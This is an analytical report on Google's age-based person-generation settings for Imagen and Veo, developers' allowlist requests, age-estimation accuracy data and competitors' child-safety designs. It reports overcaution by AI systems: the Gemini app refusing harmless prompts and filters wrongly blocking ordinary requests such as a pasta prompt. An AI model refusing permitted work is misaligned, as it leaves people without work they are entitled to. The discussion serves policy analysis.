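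Google's forum representatives gave different explanations. In reply to Rival117, a representative treated the error as correct and linked to a request form. The representative said a project might need review and approval for adults as well as children, depending on the setting and the prompt. Nobody told Rival117 whether the change was deliberate. In reply to eelclip, a representative called the error misleading and suggested reporting a bug, but also asking the account team for access. The developer who had been on the allowlist got no reply in mkcoder's thread.

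The forum marked the advice about the form as the accepted solution to Rival117's question, but it didn't solve the problem for the people who followed it. One wrote that they had filled in the form and received no confirmation, and another asked how long approval would take. A later visitor found that the link no longer worked. By May 2025 Rival117's thread had 5,921 views, while two other threads on the forum about pictures of people had fewer than a hundred each. Evidently many people were looking for an answer, though the view count doesn't measure how many developers were affected.

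In *How to enable Person and face generation via vertexai api*, a developer who wanted Imagen 3 to depict people had applied for approval "a month or two ago" with details of the project. Google hadn't responded, and it had closed the form by the time the developer went back to it. A second person in the thread, who needed pictures of people for academic work, also found the form closed.

Some restrictions on depicting adults were still in place in the spring. In *Image editing failed*, carssifier-admi posted a screenshot from 23 March 2025 in which Google refused an edit because the "Allow (Adults only)" option was "not available to you". This may not have been the same restriction, because the request used a reference image with Imagen 3, and Google still required approval for the model that handled such images. The reply suggested trying "Allow" instead. It seems strange to offer the broader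 setting to someone who couldn't use the narrower one, and the reply didn't explain it.

Google had probably lifted the general restriction on adults by 2 September 2025. By then, it documented `allow_adult` as the default for every Imagen model on Vertex AI, and a default that most customers couldn't use would make little sense. Google didn't announce the change in its release notes, and none of the affected developers reported a fix.

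### Public requests for approval

In 2025 and 2026, developers seeking approval posted on Google's forums, giving their project numbers, billing status, consent procedures and descriptions of the people they wanted to show. Many of the posts have nearly the same title and layout, as if the applicants had taken earlier posts for an official template.

None of the requests described here led to a publicly reported approval, but this is weak evidence of how often Google approves such projects. Forum posts over-represent failures, and a company whose account representative arranges approval has no reason to announce it. The posts also give only the applicant's side, and a description of careful consent procedures does not prove that the applicant followed them.

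Most replies on the Gemini API forum were the same two sentences, telling applicants with Vertex AI problems to contact their sales representative, "if you have one", or else try the Google Cloud forum. The applicants were partly at fault for posting in the wrong place, since the first forum is for the Gemini API and AI Studio, and its staff may have no power over Google Cloud's allowlist. But developers who had posted on the Google Cloud forum, including several with the same Child code, hadn't got any further.

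**Childhood photographs.** *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* asks Google to lift the Child block for three Veo models so that a documentary company can use them in a film about mothers. The company wanted to show the childhood version of each woman sitting in the interview chair and listening to the questions, with only small movements such as a nod, a slight smile or a bored look. It had signed releases from the women and promised not to invent any child characters. The thread contains no reply.

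The Turkish platform wanted to animate illustrated versions of its customers' children in short fairy tales about brushing teeth, eating vegetables and being afraid at bedtime. After a trust and safety review was suggested, the platform got the standard referral to a sales representative.

*Allowlist request for Veo 3.1 filter* came from SketchTales, an app that turns children's drawings into stories and the stories into videos. Children often draw themselves and their families, so the app needed to show children in its videos. Its developers listed their safeguards, including compliance with COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy. They also said that Google's instructions for requesting access weren't clear and asked where to apply if the forum was the wrong place. No answer appears in the thread.

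In *Request allowlist access for personGeneration*, Pereira asked for access on behalf of Wishtoria, a Brazilian company that makes picture books about a customer's child from a photograph the parent supplies. The request was for `gemini-3-pro-image`, a still-image model, and Pereira didn't mention any refusal, so Wishtoria may not have needed approval. Pereira also asked whether the post was enough to start a review or there was a form, and whether to apply through support or sales as well. The standard reply didn't directly answer either question.

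**Animated children.** Fahad_Rais's film had a clay-animation look and an invented child. *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation (image-to-video, minors)* came from Little_Learning_Lab, a channel that made educational cartoons about saving money, manners, healthy eating and science. It produced its child characters with a Gemini image model and wanted Veo to animate them. Both developers got the standard reply.

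Little_Learning_Lab added that videos made from text alone worked, but the characters looked different from scene to scene. The maker of the grandfather advertisement had the same experience. Google's stated rule also requires approval for text requests that depict children, so either the text filter misses some of them or Google enforces the rule mainly on pictures. LetsPlay received the Child code for a text prompt, so Google does block some text requests.

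**Baby clothes.** In *Generating Baby Model Images for Product Catalog*, venthan, who worked for an Indian babywear brand, wanted pictures for an internal trial showing girls of about three wearing the brand's clothes, based on photographs of the clothes laid flat. The reply said that Google's policies generally prohibit images of minors even for internal use. It suggested asking sales or support for a formal review, or using companies that specialise in child-safe synthetic images. This was the most direct answer any of these applicants received, though "generally prohibit" seems inconsistent with the `allow_all` default that Google later documented for Imagen 4.

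Michael_Epstein wanted videos of his grandchildren, and of AI-generated children for advertisements. In his example, a boy rides a bicycle in a park with his grandfather. Google's forum staff said that safety filters might be responsible, but never mentioned an allowlist. They asked for the model, the error message and the prompt, and later for the image, so that they could reproduce the problem.

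Sheldon_Kerr, a developer who wanted to generate people of all ages for marketing, objected to the standard reply more plainly than any other applicant. Sheldon_Kerr had no sales representative and pointed out that anyone with a contact at Google wouldn't be asking on a forum. The thread ends with Sheldon_Kerr asking for a way to escalate the request without such a contact.

### Requests to use an adult's likeness

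Some companies asked for the same kind of approval for adults whose faces Google had blocked. In *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, Ousmane_wodi wanted to make training and internal videos featuring the founder of WODI, a financial services platform, who had consented. Veo rejected both his photographs and AI-generated likenesses of him with a Celebrity code, so the company asked for `allow_all` and permission to use the pictures as references.

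`allow_all` wouldn't have helped, because it concerns age and the founder is an adult. Staff replied "we suspect this isn't possible", said Google probably had no programme for switching the block off, and referred the company to a sales representative. Xorax, in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 (Vertex AI)*, asked for a similar exception for invented presenters in marketing videos and got the same referral, but no opinion on whether an exception was possible.

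Google Cloud's list of codes suggests that such a programme exists. The Celebrity entry ends with the same words as the Child entry just above it, about a project not being on "the allowlist for this feature". The Celebrity sentence is ungrammatical, and Google may have copied its ending from the Child entry. But the forum representative wrote "we suspect" and "we don't think", and handled questions about a different product. Only Google Cloud's sales or support staff could tell WODI whether an exception was available.

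## How reliably a filter can tell adults from children

The `allow_adult` value works only if software can judge how old a person looks. Google's model cards and technical reports give no error rate for the classifier that does this. The best measurements are of a related technology, the software that shops and websites use to estimate a customer's age from a photo.

### Errors on photographs of real people

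NIST, the US standards institute, runs an open test of age estimators. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages it has on record. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes four sets of pictures: US police mugshots, photos from US immigration offices, visa photos from Mexico and webcam pictures from border crossings. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms, and NIST was still adding more in July 2026 (NIST, 2026).

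For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photos, the best algorithm was off by 2.2 years on average and the worst by 5.9, with a median of 3.2. Accuracy also depended on the type of photo. One algorithm was off by an average of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on the visa photos.

Small children's ages are much easier to estimate. On the Mexican visa photos, the most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. A filter is therefore unlikely to mistake a toddler for an adult, and most of the difficulty is with teenagers and young adults.

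Average error is a poor guide to how a filter performs near age 18, because an error of three years can make a 17-year-old pass for an adult but doesn't matter for a 40-year-old. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which describes a camera system for detecting working children, notes that researchers in this field instead count how many minors the software mistakes for adults. The two measures can favour different products. After NIST's July 2025 update, Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia had the lowest rate of false positives in one of the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*.

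NIST measures errors near the age limit with a rule that shops use when selling alcohol. They accept anyone who looks at least 25 and ask everyone else for identification, which leaves a margin of several years for mistakes. The table shows the share of people at each age whom three of the algorithms judged to be 25 or older in the immigration office photos.

| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
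|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 (lowest at age 17) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| roc-000 | 2.0% | 6.3% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 29.5% |
| hzailu-001 (highest at age 17) | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

Even with that margin, the best algorithm accepted about one 17-year-old in 50 and rejected roughly nine in ten 20-year-olds. A filter that accepted anyone who looked at least 18 would let through more people of both ages.

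The technology is still improving. In NIST's May 2026 results, the lowest false positive rate under the 25-year rule was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That rate may not be comparable with those in the table, since false positive rates depend heavily on the ages of the people tested.

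### Differences by sex and region of birth

The same algorithm can be reliable for one group and unreliable for another. This table shows the share of 17-year-olds judged to be 25 or older, by sex and region of birth.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
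| innovatrics-001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| yoti-003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2% | 0.6% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

Most algorithms mistook girls for adults more often than they mistook boys, although neurotechnology-000 mistook boys more often in the two groups from Africa and East Asia. The figures for East African girls have margins of error of two to five percentage points, so small differences between algorithms may be due to chance. But the gap between 17% and 0% for innovatrics-001 is far too large to be.

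If Google's classifier has a similar weakness, `allow_adult` would exclude some teenagers less reliably than others. NIST's figures can't show whether it does, because the pattern varies between algorithms. Developers can reduce these gaps. In February 2026, a new algorithm from ROC had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any entry, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

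### Different answers for the same person

Age estimates vary even between photos of the same person at nearly the same age. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age-estimation algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who photographs himself every day. The estimates for consecutive photos differed by one to three years on average, depending on the algorithm. In the first round of testing, all six algorithms made him look older than he was, often by about five years.

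The report also includes a test on a 60-second phone video of one of its authors. The age estimates varied from frame to frame while the author sat almost still, and varied more when the author talked, smiled or frowned. Thick-rimmed glasses tended to raise the estimates.

An eight-second Veo clip has 192 frames. If Google blocked a clip whenever a single frame showed someone who looked under 18, it would block many clips of young adults. Averaging the age estimates across the whole clip would give a steadier result, but could miss a child who appears only briefly. Google doesn't explain how its filter combines results from different frames.

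### When the face is generated

A generated person has no true age, so a tester has to use a substitute, such as the age in the prompt or the age human viewers would guess.

Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025), in *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, compared the age requested in each prompt with the ages that two age estimators gave for the resulting image. They wrote 12,960 prompts for selfie-style portraits, covering 30 ages from 10 to 78 and 212 nationalities, and gave them to three image models, none of them Google's. The average gap ranged from 3.0 to 5.3 years, depending on the combination of image model and estimator.

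For teenagers, the result depended heavily on the image model. With the same estimator, the average gap between requested and estimated age for ages 10 to 19 was 1.9 years for Stable Diffusion 3.5 portraits and 4.8 years for Flux portraits. Its estimates for the Flux portraits were 2.2 years above the requested age for men and only 0.7 years above for women. Novikov and colleagues found that its results were more erratic and its biases stronger on generated faces than on real ones.

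These gaps combine two errors. If someone asks for a 17-year-old and the estimator estimates the age as 24, the estimator may be wrong, or the image model may have drawn a 24-year-old. The study can't separate the two errors, so its figures aren't error rates for a filter.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight image models, attributes much of the confusion to the images themselves. The researchers found that faces requested as teenagers (10 to 19) and as young adults (20 to 39) were often impossible to tell apart by eye. They relied on their own inspection and didn't report any judgments from independent viewers, but the finding fits the other results. Some generated faces have no correct age group for even a perfect classifier to identify.

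`allow_adult` has to judge age by appearance, which age estimators also seem to learn to do. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports that an estimator's average error on one set of photos was 4.75 years when measured against the subjects' real ages and 4.22 years against their apparent ages. The same estimator tended to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's, with the switch occurring between ages 30 and 40. Near age 18, such a bias would let more minors through the filter.

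Under this standard, Google can block a picture generated from a developer's request for "a 25-year-old nurse" because the nurse looks 16. The developer would call that a mistake, but Google could say the filter worked and the image model drew her too young.

Generated scenes also differ from NIST's photos. The immigration office photos show a face looking straight at the camera against a plain background, with glasses removed. A generated scene of a family at breakfast may include a small face in profile, half hidden by a cup. But the scene also offers clues that a passport-style photo lacks, such as height and body shape, and some newer estimators analyse the body together with the face.

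### What Google has reported about its own tests

Google tested these models for child safety, but it published almost no numbers.

| Document | Child-safety or content testing | Result published |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 technical report, December 2024 | Tests against Google's policies, which cover child sexual abuse and exploitation | Fewer violations in total than Imagen 2 |
| Veo 2 model card, April 2025 | Tests of all content policies with filters on prompts and outputs | "Low violation rates" |
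| Imagen 4 model card, May 2025 | Tests of content safety, "including child safety", by teams separate from the developers | None for child safety |
| Veo 3 model card, May 2025 | Content safety tests | Google found violations and fixed specific issues before launch |
| Veo 3 technical report | Hostile prompts and image inputs, covering child sexual abuse and exploitation | No rates |

The Veo 2 result comes from Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025). The other two cards are Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) and *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025). Google's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card*, which covers a later model, refers readers to the Veo 3 card for acceptable usage.

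These tests mainly check whether a model produces abusive or otherwise forbidden content. Google Cloud gives Veo's child-safety violations their own support codes, under "Prohibited content". The `allow_adult` setting is supposed to exclude ordinary pictures of children too, such as a child eating toast. A model could pass every test in the table and still let those pictures through when a developer has chosen adults only.

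Google has software that judges apparent age and has used it to look for bias. For its technical report on Imagen 3, Google generated 100 images for each of 140 professions and sorted them by apparent age, sex and skin tone. The published age groups divide at 30 in one test and 35 in another, so they don't show how often the software makes errors near 18. Google's technical report on Veo 3 describes a similar test with 16 videos per profession but gives no results for age.

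The Veo 3 report says the model could animate a supplied picture of a real person into a "quite good" deepfake, though worse than those from dedicated tools. It does not give a figure for how often the filters stopped these deepfakes. Google also paid outside groups to test Imagen 3 and summarised their role, but did not publish their findings.

None of these tests isolates the person setting. To test it directly, researchers would send the same prompts under `allow_adult` and `allow_all`, have several people judge the ages in the results, and count both the children let through and the adults wrongly blocked. Outsiders could reliably count only the children let through, because Google doesn't release the pictures it blocks and they couldn't check whether those showed children.

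### A hypothetical example

Even an accurate filter can wrongly block many adults if most of the people it checks are adults. The numbers below are invented and aren't estimates of Google's performance.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 pictures of people under `allow_adult`, and 500 of them (5%) show minors. Suppose also that the filter catches 98% of those 500 and wrongly flags 4% of the other 9,500, which show only adults.

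- It blocks 490 pictures of minors and misses 10.
- It blocks 380 pictures of adults, which is 4% of 9,500.
- It makes 870 blocks in total, and 380 of them, about 44%, are mistakes.

Almost half of the blocked pictures would show adults, even though both rates sound good. There are 19 times as many pictures of adults as of children, so even a small error rate on the adult pictures produces many errors.

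The share of blocks that are mistaken therefore depends on both the filter and what developers ask for. The examples below apply the same filter to different mixes of requests.

| Pictures showing minors | Minors blocked | Minors missed | Adults blocked | Blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (office scenes, say) | 49 | 1 | 398 | 89% |
| 5% | 490 | 10 | 380 | 44% |
| 50% (school scenes, say) | 4,900 | 100 | 200 | 4% |

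The same filter would be wrong about nearly every office picture it blocked and right about almost every school picture it blocked, even though it missed a hundred times as many children in the school pictures.

The more adults a picture shows, the more likely the filter is to block it by mistake. If the filter had a 4% chance of wrongly flagging each adult face as a child's, and the errors were independent, a picture of ten adults would have about a 34% chance of being blocked.

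### Moving the threshold

As with the filters for harmful content, Google presumably has to choose a threshold for blocking. A stricter one misses fewer minors and blocks more adults. Continuing the hypothetical example with 5% minors:

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults blocked | Blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 1% | 50 | 95 | 17% |
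| Middle | 98% | 4% | 10 | 380 | 44% |
| Strict | 99.6% | 12% | 2 | 1,140 | 70% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one blocks eight more pictures of minors and 760 more pictures of adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which accuracy tests can't measure. Only a better classifier could reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

NIST has measured this trade-off on real faces. The table uses regula-000, one of the most accurate algorithms in the 2025 results. The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17, with less weight on the youngest, and those for adults weight ages 18 to 71 equally. The last column is a simple calculation of how many adults are younger than the cut-off, and so would fail even if the software estimated every age exactly.

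| Must look at least | Minors accepted | Adults turned away | Adults below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

The safety margin causes nearly all the wrongful rejections of adults, and weaker algorithms need a wider margin. At a cut-off of 22, roc-000 accepted 13.1% of the minors, and it took a cut-off of 31 to bring that down to 0.1%.

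A margin would probably be a bigger problem for Google's customers than for a shop. In the Imagen 3 profession test, 86% of the people who looked female appeared to be under 35, compared with 60% of those who looked male. Adults that young are more likely to fall below a cut-off of 25 or 28 than adults spread evenly up to age 71, and women would be affected most. A shop can ask a 23-year-old for identification, but a generated person has none, so the developer loses the picture.

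### Mistaken blocks that developers have reported

Developer reports cover only adults wrongly blocked as children, because developers get no error when the filter lets a child through. Some of the complaints are about Google's rule and show no sign that the classifier misjudged anything.

The best example is a storyboard for a family advertisement, which Veo refused. The classifier was apparently right, because the picture showed a boy, though the developer called the refusal a false positive. Google's own image model had made the picture, but that model has different rules about children. According to *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, both of Google's APIs gave the same result. However, Google also returned a Child code for a text prompt from which the developer had reportedly removed every reference to people, which suggests an error.

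The pasta prompt that Imagen 3 refused is a much clearer mistake, since it mentioned no child. It was a sample from eelclip, so other prompts had presumably failed too. The forum representative who called the message misleading also said that Google's filters "are not always precise" and guessed that something else in the prompt had triggered the block. Google refused the request before generating an image, so the error was in reading text, and NIST's results on faces don't apply.

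Other complaints concern a person's identity, not their age. Veo blocked the pictures of Xorax's AI-generated presenters with a Celebrity code. A classifier can't detect that a realistic face belongs to nobody, and an invented face may resemble a famous one by chance. The block on kimo_sabe's supposedly adult avatar is closer to an age error, because the avatar also received a Child code.

VASANTH_JANY, a developer, reported that Google had begun rejecting a character as a "prominent" person after several successful videos with the same character and prompt structure. If so, Google may have changed the filter or its threshold, as the developer suspected. But the post seems to come from a template. Its description of the character's origin still reads "choose one", followed by "fully AI-generated" and "my own original, custom images", so it is unclear whether the face was invented.

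## Reasons for the restrictions, and the objections

Google's documentation doesn't explain why the company limits depictions of children. Google Cloud describes `personGeneration` as giving customers "more control over the generation of people, faces, and children". That explains why a bank might choose `allow_adult` for its brochures, but not why Google Cloud customers need approval before Veo can show a child. A fuller explanation has to draw on Google's general policies and its announcements about other products.

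### The Gemini app stops drawing people

In February 2024, Google stopped the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, from generating pictures of people. The feature, launched three weeks earlier, had shown historical figures as the wrong race, and critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

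Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't always return people of one ethnicity, but it hadn't allowed for prompts where showing a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't mention children.

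Google began letting users generate images of people again in August 2024, when it moved the Gemini app to Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. It didn't give a reason for excluding minors.

Google added the API setting on 9 April 2024, less than seven weeks after the pause, when the app and the API both used Imagen 2. The two may be connected, but neither Raghavan's post nor the August announcement mentions the setting. Raghavan described the app as separate from Google's underlying models and its other products. An age setting also wouldn't have fixed the app's errors about the race of historical figures. Developers who wanted no people at all could already use `disablePersonFace`.

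The app's August rules resemble the ones Google documented for Imagen customers in September 2025, which allowed adults by default but not children or celebrities. Google may have applied one company-wide policy to both, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Google's child-safety commitments

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation", but it doesn't ban pictures of children. The 2023 version, in force when the API setting appeared, contained much the same ban. A picture of a family at breakfast complies with both versions, so `allow_adult` is far stricter than the policy.

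On 23 April 2024, two weeks after introducing the person setting, Google joined nine other AI companies in a voluntary commitment to a set of principles called Safety by Design. Jasper (2024) announced it for Google in *An update on our child safety efforts and commitments*. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to detect child sexual abuse, had drawn up the principles with All Tech Is Human, a network of people working on responsible technology. The signatories promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models could produce it, and detect it in what users upload and generate.

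Thorn (2024) published the principles in full, and none of them requires a company to refuse ordinary pictures of children. Jasper's list of Google's measures doesn't include such a rule either. The list covers cleaning the training data, blocking prompts that seek abuse material, adversarial testing and help from outside experts. Google's head of child safety policy gave a similar account that July in Thorn's *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024), and described checks on both inputs and outputs.

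The problem these measures address is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025 (The Independent, *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI images, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025 (The Free Press Journal, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

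These counts cover only what analysts found, so they can't show how much material exists. They also don't identify the tools used to make it, so they don't link any of it to Imagen or Veo. Thorn reports that offenders have built models specifically to produce abuse images, and Google's API settings can't affect those models.

### What an adults-only rule adds

Google already filters sexual content, so an adults-only rule adds protection for children only if it blocks images that filter misses. For example, `allow_adult` should block a suggestive picture of a child even if the picture scores just below the filter's threshold for sexual content.

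OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives an idea of how much a second filter can help. Given prompts designed to break OpenAI's rules, the model's standard mode produced 685 forbidden images. The filter that checks images missed 87 of them. A separate filter that checks prompts would have caught 60 of those, leaving 27. If the two filters' mistakes had been unrelated, about 20 would have got through, so the filters shared some blind spots, but the second was still well worth having.

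That test covered every kind of forbidden content, including violence, and both filters screened for the same violations. An age filter screens for something different, so it might add more. It would probably add least for older teenagers, whom age classifiers most often mistake for adults.

Legal limits on testing are another argument for a broad rule. In the United States, companies can't test their models with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material, which makes filters for it hard to check, as OpenAI explained in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). Anyone can legally test an age filter with ordinary pictures of children, so a company that can't fully test its abuse filter has good reason to add a cruder rule based on age.

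The protection this rule gives also depends on who can switch it off. If any customer can choose `allow_all`, a customer who wants to make abusive pictures will choose it. The adults-only default still helps somewhat, because an app's developer sets the parameter, and its users usually can't change it. A greeting-card company that leaves `allow_adult` in place prevents its users from generating images of children, whatever they type. To stop a malicious developer, Google needs the approval requirement as well.

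Thorn also warns that offenders turn innocent pictures of children into abuse images. Refusing to generate innocent pictures would leave offenders with fewer pictures to alter, but they can already find many photographs of children online, so this is a weak argument for blocking pictures of invented children.

The case for restrictions is much stronger for photographs of real children. In January 2026, The Independent reported an outcry over users getting Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, to sexualise images of women and children. X responded by restricting edits to pictures of people in revealing clothes. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those fakes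 may have come from ordinary editing software. Even so, the harm to an identifiable child supports a stricter rule for uploaded photographs than for text prompts, and the Gemini API applied such a rule to Veo.

An output filter also leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Thorn explains that a model trained on adult sexual content and innocent pictures of children can combine the two, even if it has never seen an abuse image. At the TrustCon panel, Devon Hopkins of Invoke, a company that helps studios use openly licensed models, described a plan to look into removing children from the training data altogether. Hopkins acknowledged that nobody could then use the model to illustrate a children's book.

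*Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway, which makes AI video tools, screens sexual content out of its training data, whether it shows adults or minors. If the screening works, the model can still learn to depict children in ordinary scenes but has little sexual material to combine with those scenes. Google's published measures for training data cover abuse material and other exploitative or illegal content, but don't mention legal adult material.

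An adults-only rule probably prevents some abusive images, especially when users can upload photographs and customers need approval to lift the rule. Nobody outside Google can estimate how many, because Google hasn't published a count of the abusive pictures that pass the sexual-content filter and then fail the age check.

### The developers' objections

Developers complain most about losing ordinary uses. Some have had projects blocked by Google's filters, and others have asked for approval. Their projects include fairy tales about brushing teeth, a family advertisement, and a documentary with childhood photographs of women who are now mothers. Under its use policy, Google may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", which would cover several of these projects even if the policy did forbid pictures of children.

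In Google's defence, wrongly allowing content can do more harm than wrongly blocking it. A company whose advertisement is wrongly blocked loses some time and money, but it can hire actors or an illustrator instead. A sexualised video of a real child can cause lasting harm. Google also can't verify from a web form that a parent has agreed to the use of a photograph. This defence is strong for the documentary and the Turkish platform's illustrations of its customers' children, but weak for Fahad_Rais's clay-animation film, since the child was invented and nobody would mistake the result for a recording. Google also weakens its case by letting users generate children with its image models but not animate them with Veo.

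The second complaint is that the rules are unclear and change without notice. Imagen 4's documented default changed with no release note, and some Imagen 3 customers suddenly needed approval to depict adults. Google could reply that detailed explanations help people evade its filters, which its use policy prohibits. That justifies keeping the classifier's threshold secret, but not using one support code for both a wrong setting and a missing approval, because knowing which applies wouldn't help anyone get past either.

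OpenAI's refusals, like Google's, can be hard to interpret. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, GunnarAndRiby asked why the company's video model had blocked a request involving a teddy bear and a toy rabbit. The person who replied could only guess that the toys resembled copyrighted characters.

Paying customers also object that they can't appeal a blocked request. They can send feedback or ask their account team, if they have one, but Google Cloud presents feedback as a way to improve its products and doesn't promise an answer. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, says the company notifies users once it has confirmed a violation. A blocked request isn't a confirmed violation, so a developer whose picture of a 25-year-old is mistaken for one of a child and blocked may never hear from Google.

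Reviewing every blocked picture by hand would be expensive, and Google didn't charge for the Imagen pictures it blocked. Reviewing a whole project once is much cheaper, and Google Cloud already has an allowlist for that purpose. Google could answer most of this complaint without loosening any filter by publishing its criteria and a deadline for decisions.

### How OpenAI and Runway treat children

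OpenAI's rules show that a large company can let customers generate pictures of children without approving each customer individually. In March 2025, OpenAI launched an image model in ChatGPT that could produce photorealistic children from a text prompt, and it planned to offer the model to API customers too. It didn't let users edit uploaded photographs of children. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the classifier that enforced this rule. The classifier sorted uploaded images into those with no photorealistic person, those with only adults and those with a child, and OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it caught 97% of the photorealistic children, but about a fifth of the images it labelled as showing a photorealistic child did not show one.

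In another test, with prompts based on real use, OpenAI's whole system refused 0.7% of the requests that its policies allowed. The test covered every subject, so the rate for pictures of children could be higher. OpenAI's system cards for its 2026 image model and the later ChatGPT Images 2.5 don't mention the ban on editing photographs of children, so the company may have lifted it.

OpenAI set similar limits for video. In June 2026, its guide for API developers stated that the API rejected any input image with a human face, which is stricter than Google's adults-only rule for Veo. Yet the guide also included a sample text prompt for a video of a child flying a red kite in a park. OpenAI's consumer service, by contrast, accepted photographs of people in March 2026 if the user attested that the people shown had consented, with stricter moderation for children and people who looked young, according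 to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

Runway prohibits the sexualisation of children, scans uploads for known and new abuse material, and has staff review everything its systems flag. In 2025 it sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. McDowell doesn't mention any ban on ordinary pictures of children, though this summary of Runway's approach may leave some rules out.

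These examples show that the more permissive design is commercially feasible, but not how safe it is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 0.52% of the prompts meant to produce forbidden sexual images produced one that passed all the filters of the company's main model. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for images of minors, although it describes extra evaluations for risks involving them.

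### Three designs compared

Google has used all three of the designs below, sometimes for the same model. Veo on Google Cloud, for example, combines an adults-only default with individual approval.

| | Forbid minors by default | Allow all ages and filter harmful content | Approve customers one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family scene from text | Blocked until the developer changes the setting | Allowed | Allowed after approval |
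| A customer who wants abusive pictures | Can change the setting, unless approval is required | Faces only the content filters | Must first deceive a reviewer |
| An app user who wants abusive pictures | Faces the age filter and the content filters | Faces only the content filters | Faces only the content filters if the app has approval |
| Adults who look young | Sometimes blocked as children | Less likely to be blocked | Less likely to be blocked after approval |
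| Small developers | Lose little if they can change the setting | Lose little | May wait indefinitely for an answer |

An adults-only default that anyone can change places little burden on developers, since changing it takes one line of code. It ensures that an app shows children only if someone decided it should, but it hardly hinders a malicious customer.

Allowing all ages serves legitimate developers best, but preventing misuse then depends entirely on the content filters. The Grok episode shows what can happen when those filters are too weak, particularly when users can supply photographs of real people.

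Individual approval is the only one of the three that lets Google review a customer's purpose and consent procedures before the customer makes anything. That review is valuable when a company wants to animate photographs of real children, but it adds a lot of work and little extra safety when the project is a cartoon about saving money. Individual approval also favours companies that have an account representative.

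A mixture would probably work better than any one design. Google could keep adults only as the default, let any developer choose `allow_all` for text prompts, and require approval only for uploaded photographs of children. OpenAI's rules suggest that treating text and photographs differently is practical, and Google already did so for Veo on the Gemini API, where the main thing missing was the developer's choice.

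### What Imagen 4's default suggests

By February 2026, Google's documentation listed `allow_all` as the default for Imagen 4 on Vertex AI. If the documentation was accurate, Google had decided that its other filters were good enough for ordinary pictures of children in that product. The danger remained, since the IWF's counts were rising. Competition may have played a part, because OpenAI had allowed children in images made from text since March 2025.

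Google didn't publish the results of any test that led to the change, and it kept `allow_adult` as the documented default for the same Imagen 4 models on the Gemini API. The new default therefore isn't evidence that Google's filters had improved or that the adults-only rule had been useless.

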